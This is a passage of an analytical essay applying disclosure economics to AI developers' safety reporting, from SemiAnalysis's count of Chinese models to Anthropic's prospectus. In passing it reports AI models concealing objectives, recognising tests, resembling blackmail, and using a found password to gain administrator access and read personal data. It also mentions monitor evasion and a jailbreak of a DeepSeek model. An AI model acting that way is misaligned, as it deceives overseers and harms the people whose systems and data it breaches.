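| Chance that a firm has evidence (p) | Firms with evidence stay silent below (t) | Share of all firms that are silent | Share of silent firms hiding a result |
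|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When p is 0.5, the firms that hide a result have an average quality of 0.21, but readers estimate every silent firm's quality at 0.41 because they cannot tell the hiders from the firms that never ran a test. Readers therefore underestimate the untested firms, which average 0.5. Doubt about whether a test took place helps firms hide poor results, and this advantage shrinks only slowly as the doubt does. Even when nine firms in ten have evidence, those in the bottom quarter can gain by hiding it.

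A reader who notices a missing result should find out whether anyone ran the test before guessing how it came out. Dye showed in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that the more likely investors are to learn that a firm has information, the less of it the firm can withhold. An AI developer might have advertised for biosecurity testers, or promised in its safety framework to run a certain test before every release. Either fact makes it more likely that the developer has a result, so a missing result looks worse.

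The timing of a later disclosure can also show that a firm was holding something back. Jung and Kwon point out that a firm sometimes responds to outside bad news by publishing information showing that things are less bad than people feared. If an outside laboratory gets dangerous help from a model in 30% of attempts, and the developer answers within days with a months-old internal test that found 10%, then the developer had the 10% figure for months without publishing it.

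Prompt publication does not prove openness either. The model in *Not Only What But Also When* predicts that managers make voluntary disclosures earlier when they care more about the short-term share price, for example because they are about to issue new shares. A developer preparing a share offering could publish quickly for that reason alone.

Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain. He suggests that they may want a reputation for being forthcoming or fear a lawsuit if they stay quiet, whereas the manager in the models cares only about today's price. A firm that publishes a result it could safely have hidden is probably thinking beyond the next few months, which is one reason a published failure is such strong evidence of genuine transparency.

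### Whether readers draw the conclusion

Unraveling also needs sceptical readers, and many people are not sceptical enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with a laboratory game. One player, the sender, saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to the other player, the receiver, or show nothing, but could not lie. The receiver guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. If everyone reasoned as the theory assumes, senders would show every number above 1, and receivers would guess 1 when shown nothing.

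Senders showed high numbers but withheld low ones, and many receivers guessed too high when they saw a blank. Senders' stated expectations about these guesses were accurate on average and strongly predicted how much they withheld. Suppose senders hide 1s and 2s in equal numbers, so that a blank is worth 1.5 on average, but receivers guess 2.5. A sender with a 2 then gains half a point by hiding it, and will keep hiding it as long as receivers guess above 2.

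The receivers were too trusting when they had no repeated feedback on their guesses. Readers of safety reports are in much the same position. Someone who assumes that an unreported test went well usually never finds out the result, so experience doesn't correct the habit.

Shoppers made a similar mistake with salad dressing. Until a federal law made nutrition labels compulsory in the mid-1990s, American food companies could generally choose whether to print them. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, Alan Mathios (2000) compared supermarket sales before and after the change. Before it, all the low-fat dressings carried a nutrition label and most of the higher-fat ones did not, much as the theory predicts. But the dressings with the most fat lost significant market share once they had to carry labels. If shoppers had already taken a missing label to mean a lot of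 fat, they would have learned little from the new ones. Some of the drop may have come from the attention the law drew to fat, but the drop is hard to explain unless many shoppers had failed to notice the missing labels.

### A count of 857 Chinese releases

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, published a review of safety disclosures for AI models. According to The Indian Express, it covered 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis found a published safety result that it could match to the specific model for 31 of them (3.6%). Only nine (1.1%) had such a result at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models.

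The percentage depends heavily on what SemiAnalysis counted. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis searched model cards, launch notes and technical reports for results on 741 product models and 116 research models. It counted only figures or substantive findings on matters such as harmful output, privacy or dangerous capabilities, not general statements that a company had trained its model safely. It also did not credit a main model's result to its other sizes and versions. That rule is reasonable because a smaller version may behave differently, but a company that tests its flagship thoroughly and releases it in nine other sizes would score only 10%. SemiAnalysis warned against using the percentages to rank companies on safety, because companies name and divide their versions differently.

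Smith shows that in the Dye model, if quality follows a normal distribution, how often firms disclose depends only on how likely they are to have evidence, not on their average quality. A company that rarely publishes may therefore have models as safe as those of a company that publishes often.

SemiAnalysis also stressed that finding no published result does not prove that nobody ran a test. For ordinary content safety, many of the tests have probably been run. DeepSeek says it conducts safety evaluations and adversarial testing, and Compliance Week reports that Chinese regulators already collect information on safety controls during inspections. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance obligation. A company that tests to satisfy a regulator has little reason to show the result to anyone else. Unraveling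 works only on firms that care what readers infer from their silence, and if the regulator has seen the result and customers don't ask, the company gains nothing by publishing it.

A safety index from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, shows a similar contrast. According to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had no public safety framework, but the institute credited Chinese firms with stronger baseline accountability on some indicators because of binding domestic rules.

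Chinese developers that publish no test results on dangerous capabilities may have none to publish. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests across cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. It also noted that China's binding rules mostly cover applications and do not require developers to assess risks based on a model's capabilities. If the companies ran no tests, their silence is less dishonest, but their models are no safer. A reader who worries about the danger should find an untested model about as troubling as one whose results were hidden.

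Readers can look for evidence outside the companies' own publications. CAICT, a state-affiliated research institute, invited Chinese companies to register models for safety assessments in June and July 2026. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the institute issues certificates and publicises results. Because registration is voluntary, readers must still work out what a model's absence from the list means.

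Outsiders can also test the models. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* describes how testers at the China Media Project, a research group, used a simple trick to get instructions for weapons and drugs from a DeepSeek model. The article also cites a figure from deep in DeepSeek's technical papers showing that such tricks worked on the company's model up to three times as often as on comparable models from other developers. DeepSeek had published a result that a firm managing its image would prefer to omit, though few readers would have seen it.

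The count covers only Chinese companies. American developers have published system cards for some of their major models, but SemiAnalysis gave no comparable percentage for them. That percentage might also have been low if SemiAnalysis had counted every size and variant since 2021 in the same way. The 3.6% therefore cannot show how far apart the two countries are.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

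A company's silence is easier to interpret when someone has asked every company the same questions. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have done this since 2023 for the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover its distribution and use. The team asked companies to submit their own reports and collected the information itself for six of the companies.

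The companies scored about 41 out of 100 on average, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports the steepest falls, from 60 to 31 for Meta and from 55 to 18 for the French company Mistral. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2.

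Part of the fall in the average comes from changes to the Index. The team rewrote many of the indicators, and the four companies it scored for the first time all landed in the bottom half. Adding those companies cannot explain why Meta's and Mistral's scores fell, but harder questions might explain part of those drops.

An omission is more informative when the company has answered the question before. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it did not. A company that has calculated these figures once can presumably do it again, so p is close to 1 and the company can't plausibly claim ignorance. But AI21 Labs still scored 66, the third-highest result, so the missing figures are weak evidence that it generally hides things.

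The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses. Corporate buyers can ask questions before they sign a contract and walk away if they don't like the answers, so they resemble the theory's sceptical readers more than the public does. This is one possible explanation for the high scores, but three companies are too few to confirm it. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. If that is right, unraveling stops well before the bottom, because readers punish the least open companies and hardly distinguish among the rest.

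The Index gives points for disclosing information, whatever the information reveals. A company could earn a point for publishing an alarming test result and lose one for withholding a reassuring result.

### Late and missing cards in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish its safety results until April. It described the March version as experimental and said a model card would follow when the model became generally available. Stanford HAI notes that the delay led British lawmakers to question whether Google had kept its public commitments. In August, 60 of them signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking a pledge it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

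OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in early February and published its system card on 25 February. In April, OpenAI defended the lack of a system card for GPT-4.1 by saying it was not a frontier model. Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report.

An explanation like OpenAI's, that it publishes system cards only for frontier models, is useful because readers can test it. If that is the rule, OpenAI should also have skipped cards for other models about as capable as the one released without a card, and it should be able to explain how it decides which models count as frontier. The rule would deserve more trust if OpenAI had published it beforehand than if outsiders learned of it only when a card was missing.

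xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report, and researchers at rival companies criticised it publicly. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, then wrote that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. This removed the doubt that protects a silent firm in Dye's model, because readers now knew that results existed and that xAI had not shared them. The company later published a model card dated 20 August, six weeks after the release. The criticism may have prompted the card, or xAI may simply have been slow to write it. The dates fit both explanations.

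SemiAnalysis found only 31 disclosures, and 22 of them were not available by launch. A late card may be as complete as one published on the day of release, but by the time it appears, customers have started using the model and reviewers have formed their opinions. Readers can tell what went wrong from the dates of the tests. If the developer finished testing before launch, it let people use the model without results that it already had. If it tested afterwards, it released the model without knowing the results itself, which is a failure of caution more than of openness.

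### Models used only inside the company

Readers can notice a missing card when they know about the release. But developers also use models internally, sometimes long before customers get them, and documents tied to a release can omit this period entirely. Readers who don't know about the internal use can't infer anything from a developer's silence about it, so unraveling cannot begin.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) focuses on models that do privileged work inside a developer, such as conducting AI research, writing training data or maintaining core systems. Such a model, if misaligned or compromised, could insert flaws into code or corrupt the training data of its successors. California's law and the European Union's code of practice both touch on internal use, but neither specifies which details developers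 should disclose.

The paper proposes that developers answer questions in four areas:

- **Capabilities:** how internal models differ from the public ones, and how they score on a few tests relevant to automating AI research.
- **Usage:** which tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safety measures:** how the developer monitors the models, and whether it has tried to defeat its own monitoring.
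- **Governance:** who can use the models, which uses the developer prohibits, and how it responds to worrying behaviour.

Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting test scores at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. The schedule matters as much as the scores, because once a developer has promised a report every 90 days, outsiders will notice a missing one even if they have never heard of the model it would have described.

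The paper discusses several risks of its proposal. Figures on computing power could reveal a company's strategy and push rivals to speed up their own research. Details of the safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get round them. To reduce these risks, the paper suggests publishing summaries, delaying some details, and giving the sensitive ones to regulators or to auditors bound by confidentiality agreements. It concedes that this cannot remove the risk to a company's reputation, because a regulator may still dislike what it reads. For the reader, that risk doesn't justify silence, because a firm that is only performing transparency would want to hide the practices that would alarm a regulator.

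Some of this information is already public. Anthropic reported that its staff saw an average fourfold gain in productivity from a model called Mythos Preview, and it disclosed the model's cyber capabilities before release. Such examples show that a developer can discuss internal models without ruinous consequences, but not what it would disclose about a model whose internal use had gone badly.

### Testing the innocent explanations

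Developers who withhold information most often cite trade secrets. Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines proprietary information as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of a firm's future cash flows. By this definition, an embarrassing safety result is also proprietary, because it drives customers away. Readers need a narrower test: whether a rival could use the information to build a better product. A list of training data would meet this test, but the percentage of dangerous requests that a model refuses usually would not. Readers can also check whether the firm published the same kind of figure when the figure was good, since a real trade secret would have been withheld then too.

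Security justifies withholding some details temporarily. A developer that has found a way around its own safeguards should not publish the method before fixing the problem. It can still disclose that it ran the test, how severe the finding was, and when it will release more. If that date passes without an update, readers have grounds to doubt the security justification. If the details must stay private permanently, the developer can show them to an independent expert, and readers can ask whether that expert saw the full results or only a selection.

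Companies sometimes stay silent because nobody has agreed that such information should be public, and asking them for it is the way to test this. When the Index's researchers first asked companies for reports in 2024, they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, so much of the earlier silence evidently had little to do with secrecy. The lack of an agreed norm becomes a weaker excuse as more companies publish. In 2025, IBM disclosed information on six indicators that no other company did, so the absence of those details elsewhere reveals little so far. If half the industry begins to publish them, readers will have good reason to ask why the rest do not.

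## What it costs to make a false or empty statement

A developer that publishes something may still tell readers very little. A firm that doesn't care about safety can write that safety is its highest priority as easily as one that does. To decide how much a statement is worth, economists ask what the speaker would lose if it were false. That depends on who can check it, what they can do about a falsehood, and how much the speaker gains by being believed.

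### Cheap talk

Unraveling works because the firms in that theory publish evidence they cannot fake. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied what economists call cheap talk, meaning claims that cost nothing to make and that the listener cannot verify. They showed that cheap talk can still inform people, but that it conveys less the further the speaker's interests are from the listener's.

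Suppose a developer knows how safe its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and wants readers to overestimate it by 10 points. It doesn't want a larger overestimate, because customers who trusted the model far too much would have accidents with it. If readers believed exact figures, the developer would add 10 to the true one. Readers who expected this would subtract 10, the developer would then add 20, and soon readers would learn nothing from exact figures.

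The developer can credibly convey only whether the model is below or above 30, which leads readers to estimate 15 or 65. A developer whose model is at exactly 30 wants an estimate of 40. Both estimates are 25 points away from that, so it gains nothing by lying. Developers whose models are below 30 do better with the lower estimate, and those whose models are above 30 do better with the higher one. If the developer wanted readers to overestimate the model by 25 points or more, they could learn nothing from what it said.

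A company that only wants to look as safe as possible will always choose the most flattering words, so readers learn nothing from its general assurances. But companies also share some interests with their readers. When a developer warns customers not to calculate drug doses with its model, the warning is believable even though it takes little effort to issue, because the developer and its customers want to avoid the same accidents.

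### When an act tells two firms apart

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how an act can carry information that words cannot. In his example, employers would pay 2 to a productive worker and 1 to a less productive one, but they can't tell which is which. Each unit of education costs a less productive worker 1 and a productive worker ½. If employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, a less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so he doesn't get the education. A productive worker does, because he spends only 0.75 for the same gain. Education doesn't make anyone more productive in this model, and it works as a signal only because it costs the two groups different amounts.

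For disclosures, an act tells genuine firms from performing ones when

cost to a genuine firm ≤ benefit of being believed < cost to a performing firm

Suppose two firms have each published a summary of their safety tests, one accurate and one false, and being believed is worth 10 to each. A post about safety policy costs either firm 1, so both write one and readers can't use it to tell the firms apart. Releasing the raw test records costs 3 for the firm whose summary matches them and 30 for the firm whose summary doesn't, so only the first gains by releasing them.

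| Act | Cost if genuine | Cost if performing | Who does it for a benefit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy post | 1 | 1 | Both |
| Safety conference | 9 | 9 | Both |
| Large advertising campaign | 12 | 12 | Neither |
| Raw test records | 3 | 30 | Only the genuine firm |

The conference costs three times as much as a genuine firm's records, but it doesn't help people tell genuine firms from performing ones, because it costs both the same. People are impressed by expense, but it helps them tell the firms apart only when it is higher for a firm that is faking transparency.

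Most of the performing firm's cost of 30 comes from the risk of exposure. The total might consist of 3 for preparing the records, as for any firm, plus a 45% chance of a scandal that costs 60. If outsiders had only a 10% chance of spotting the mismatch, the total would fall to 9 and the performing firm would release its records too. With these numbers, releasing records separates the firms only if the chance of detection is above about 12%, so records that nobody reads are worth little more than a policy post. A performing firm would also release its records, even at the full cost of 30, if an approaching share offering raised the value of being believed to 40.

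### Admissions against interest

American courts normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. Rule 804(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception because people rarely invent things that hurt them. The exception applies if the speaker is unavailable to testify and the statement was so damaging to the speaker, for example by inviting a lawsuit or a prosecution, that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it.

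In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the US Supreme Court limited the hearsay exception for statements against interest. Police had found cocaine in a man's rented car, and he admitted knowing about it but named someone else as the owner. The Court held that the exception covers only the parts of a confession that incriminate the speaker, not the surrounding parts that shift the blame. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor observed that mixing falsehood with self-incriminating truth is an effective way to lie. Similarly, a system card's admission of an embarrassing result is good evidence of that result, but not of the reassuring claims in the chapters around it.

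Intelligence analysts trust damaging admissions for much the same reason courts do, but they also ask whether a deceiver would give up some damaging truth to be believed. Psychologists have found that this can work. In *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (1993), Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle gave students acting as jurors different versions of a trial. In the criminal case, the damaging evidence about the defendant was absent, came from the prosecutor, or came first from the defence lawyer. The evidence did less harm when the defence volunteered it, and the analysis suggested this was because jurors then found the defence more credible. In a Straits Times column, *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, Parmy Olson of Bloomberg traces similar findings back to the 1940s and notes that admitting weaknesses works especially well on educated or sceptical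 audiences, a group that includes most people who read system cards.

A later experiment by Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003) found that the advantage disappeared when the opposing lawyer told jurors that the defence had used this tactic on them. Readers can protect themselves in a similar way by asking what the firm lost by the admission. If a journalist was about to publish the fact anyway, the firm lost almost nothing. Anthropic's report in June that its model had got worse in some conversations about suicide is much better evidence of openness, because outsiders might not have noticed for months and the admission would not attract customers.

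### The warnings about Claude Mythos Preview

Some admissions of danger are also boasts. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too good at finding security flaws for general release. It claimed that the model had found thousands of serious flaws across every major operating system and web browser. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to selected partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could repair their software first. According to The Star's *Mythos AI alarm bells* (2026), the heads of America's biggest banks met the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary that week to discuss the model.

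Critics saw the launch of Claude Mythos as a sales campaign. David Sacks, who heads President Trump's technology advisory council, told people to take the threat seriously but added that Anthropic had "a history of scare tactics". Alex Stamos of the security startup Corridor also thought the threat was real, but mocked the company's cute cartoons about products supposedly too dangerous to use. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive comparing the launch to threatening people with a bomb and selling them a shelter for $100 million.

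There was a precedent in 2019, when OpenAI held back its model GPT-2 as too dangerous and later released it. Olson writes that the only result was more curiosity about OpenAI. El Mostrador's *Por qué las grandes compañías de IA quieren que les tengamos miedo* (2026) points out that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was an OpenAI executive at the time. In the same article, Shannon Vallor, who teaches the ethics of AI at the University of Edinburgh, argues that portraying the danger as almost supernatural makes the public feel powerless, as if only the companies could help.

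Some critics disputed the capability itself. *Yann Le Cun, ancien directeur scientifique en IA chez Meta*, a French article, reports a claim by the security company Aisle that smaller, cheaper models could reproduce much of the analysis Anthropic had shown. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, blamed the drama on "self-delusion". This charge differs from Sacks's because people who delude themselves are sincere. Several critics had commercial interests too. Aisle sells security, Altman runs a competitor, and Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was planning a restricted release of its own cybersecurity system.

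Government testers settled part of the argument. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) called the model a step up from earlier ones, with the clearest gains in simulated attacks that take many steps. In later tests, AISI had a newer version attack two simulated company networks. It completed the first in 6 of 10 attempts and the second, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, luck could easily explain the gap between 6 and 3. The networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them.

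The evidence from real software is more mixed. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities*, Mozilla credited the model with finding 271 flaws in Firefox, but the official notice for that release listed just over 40 catalogued security flaws and credited only three to Claude. Many of the 271 were therefore probably minor. Mozilla added that an elite human researcher could have found all of them. Sceptics cited by the research organisation Epoch AI also noted that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks and was released without causing a catastrophe.

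The case for sincerity rests partly on people's judgement of Anthropic's leaders. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, considered an earlier accusation by Sacks and concluded, from long experience of companies' claims, that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark weren't faking it. A statement by Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, is firmer evidence. The State of AI reports that in September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The estimate might impress people with the technology's power, but admitting that there is no plan does little to promote the company.

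Anthropic's warnings have also had drawbacks for the company. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek article relaying Politico's reporting, says that Anthropic later told investors its public positions on AI safety could bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government purchasing. In June the company had to send technical staff to Washington to argue against an export control on its models. The Commerce Department lifted the control at the end of the month. It is unclear how much Anthropic's warnings contributed to the control.

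Withholding the model is a poor signal of its power because it costs an honest company more than a bluffing one. Suppose a general release would earn 50 if the model is as powerful as the company claims and 5 if it is ordinary. Withholding it then costs the honest company 50 and the bluffing company only 5. Giving outside experts access to the model is better evidence, because an honest company loses little by it, while a bluffing company can expect Apple's engineers or AISI's testers to discover the bluff within weeks.

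Anthropic passed that test on whether Mythos Preview was unusually capable, although the size of its lead is still disputed. But passing it is little evidence of motive, because with a model this capable, a worried company and one seeking publicity could both have issued the warning, restricted the release and invited the testers. A bank can decide whether to repair its software without knowing Anthropic's motive.

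### Promises that readers can score later

A company risks little on the day it makes a promise, but readers can later compare the promise with what the company did. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments on AI, including testing models before release and protecting their weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 signatories, using what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

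The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 of the companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and the companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. A firm might guard its weights well but keep its methods secret for sound security reasons. The low scores therefore show mainly that the public cannot tell whether companies kept their word. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, because the White House created no way to monitor them and left much of the wording vague. It is easy to check whether a company pays outsiders for reporting flaws, for example, but hard to say whether it "empowers" its safety team. They also point out that readers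 often can't tell whether a company changed anything because of its promise. A company that would have tested its models anyway had to do nothing extra to keep a promise to test them.

Anthropic made a more precise promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASL) with stricter safeguards at higher levels. In September 2023 the company committed to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the current policy did not define ASL-4 as promised.

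A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that the policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was nearing a threshold, and the new policy lacked them. The company left this change out of its main list of revisions but discussed it in a marked-up document linked from the same page. That disclosure makes deliberate concealment less likely, though few readers would look hard enough to find it.

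The larger change came in February 2026. Anthropic had earlier said it would pause training if a model crossed certain thresholds before adequate safeguards were ready. *Longitudinal review*, published on an anonymous site critical of the company, describes how the new version replaced several firm commitments with public goals and made some decisions to delay depend more on what competitors did. Anthropic said openly that parts of its earlier approach had not worked. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

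That argument may be right, but it was already available in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. A pledge to pause is informative only if the company would keep it when pausing became expensive. Readers now know that this one did not last that long, so they should give less weight to Anthropic's next similar promise. The critics concede in their own review that the revision does not prove bad faith, and a company that publicly explains why it is abandoning a promise is at least more open than one that lets it lapse.

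The same month, Anthropic kept a different commitment despite serious consequences. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War labelled it a supply-chain risk. According to Fortune (2026), the department said by June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other systems. Few firms would accept such consequences for the sake of appearances. But the refusal is evidence about how Anthropic limits the use of its models and only weak evidence about whether it would stop training one, so readers should score each commitment separately.

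Other developers have weakened their promises too. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were "moving the goalposts" on safety, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). None of the companies it graded got more than a C+. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, so it is an interested party, but anyone can compare old and new versions of a policy. When four rivals loosen their promises in the same period, competition is a more likely cause than four separate cases of insincerity. The cause makes little difference to someone deciding whether to rely on the next promise.

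### What Anthropic told its investors

Companies choose their words more carefully when they can be sued over them. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a registration statement that contains a materially false claim or omits an important fact, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The company's directors, the officers who sign the statement and the banks that underwrite the offering can also be liable. Investors misled by a blog post generally have to prove intent or recklessness.

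Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the risk section takes up 93 of the 335 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted about 69,800 words in that section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. The company warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models' capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. It also says it may become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, because they have become better at concealing their objectives.

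| Subject | What Anthropic or its staff published voluntarily | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Amodei put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% | AI "could" pose existential risks |
| Models that recognise tests | This may happen more often than the company believes | This is a "significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" |
| Pace of development | Amodei's September essay called for pacing the frontier | Continuous, overlapping releases are inherent to staying at the frontier |
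| Safety research | About 6% of research computing power in a sample week in July | No figure for spending |

The investor disclosures in the last three rows come from a draft that Wang and Soni of Reuters reviewed in September. They also noted that Anthropic released a new Opus model ten days after Amodei's essay. Investors got a plainer account of the pace of development, but the voluntary statements were more specific about the odds of catastrophe and the resources for safety, even though they carried less legal risk.

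The company's technical reports are less alarming than either column. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and its later rating for misalignment was higher but still only "low". The reports are consistent with the prospectus because they estimate how dangerous the company's current models are, while a risk factor describes something that could happen, however unlikely.

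Lawyers also write risk factors to protect the company. Shareholders may sue over a danger that the company left out, but seldom over one that never materialised, so listing everything is safest. Courts can dismiss a claim that a forecast was misleading if specific warnings accompanied it. CBS News quotes Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, as saying that long lists of risks are common in such filings. Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that SpaceX, which also owns an AI developer, listed its risks in only 38 pages. Anthropic's extra pages may reflect greater candour, greater danger or more cautious lawyers.

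thezvi read the same filing as too reassuring. In his view, Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and without saying who would cause it, and played down its willingness to pay for safety, so as to sound like a normal company. Investors give Anthropic a reason to do this, since many would dislike a promise to give up profits. It has to warn them enough to avoid lawsuits and reassure them enough to sell shares.

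A company therefore risks fairly little by including a warning in a risk section, and readers learn more from the section's statements about past events. In lawsuits against Alphabet and Facebook, a federal appeals court let shareholders argue that a company had misled them by describing something that had already happened as only a possibility. A company that writes "could" about a past event now takes a legal risk. Anthropic states as fact that its models have behaved in ways resembling blackmail, and that four of them gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reports that in one case a model used a password it had discovered to become an administrator, then changed system settings and read someone's personal information.

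Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of these models pursuing goals beyond their tasks or trying to evade oversight. Of the statements in a prospectus, reassurances like this cost the company most if they prove false, so they deserve more weight there than in a blog post. But the wording limits that cost, because a company can truthfully say it "found no evidence" even if it did not look hard.

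The clearest sign that liability changed what Anthropic disclosed is that it amended this filing about the research threshold in November, a day after releasing the calmer card for Mythos 5.2.

### Laws that put a price on safety statements

Three sets of rules now attach penalties to what developers publish about safety, or fail to publish.

| Law | What it penalises | Largest fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
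| California's SB 53 | False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, missing reports, breaking one's own safety framework | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | False statements and missing reports | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | Breaches of the developer's duties, including misleading answers to regulators | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible since August 2026 |

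The American fines are small for the largest developers. thezvi gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. If a false statement had a 10% chance of leading to a $1 million fine, its expected cost would be $100,000, which the company takes in in under a minute. The European maximum is much larger. At 3% of Anthropic's $35 billion revenue over the preceding twelve months, it would be about $1.05 billion.

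Besides leading to a fine, an investigation can expose a company's internal records, and shareholders can use a finding against the company in their own lawsuits. California's law also lets the attorney general enforce safety frameworks that were previously voluntary promises. That makes a precise framework better evidence than it used to be, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge less than two months after the law took effect, although the reasons it gave concerned competition. The law exempts false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

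No fine for a false or missing safety disclosure under these laws appears to have become public by the end of October 2026. New York's law was not yet in force, and the European Commission had held the power to fine developers of general-purpose models for less than three months. In California, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this and called the framework's wording ambiguous, which shows how vague language makes a promise less risky to make even when a law backs it. Regulators have, however, punished exaggerated claims about what AI can do. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for overstating their use of AI.

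Until regulators use the new powers, developers have to guess how likely a penalty is, and a firm inclined to mislead will probably guess low. The first few cases will matter more than the maximum fines, especially if a regulator penalises a true but misleading statement, because a firm performing transparency would prefer that kind of statement.

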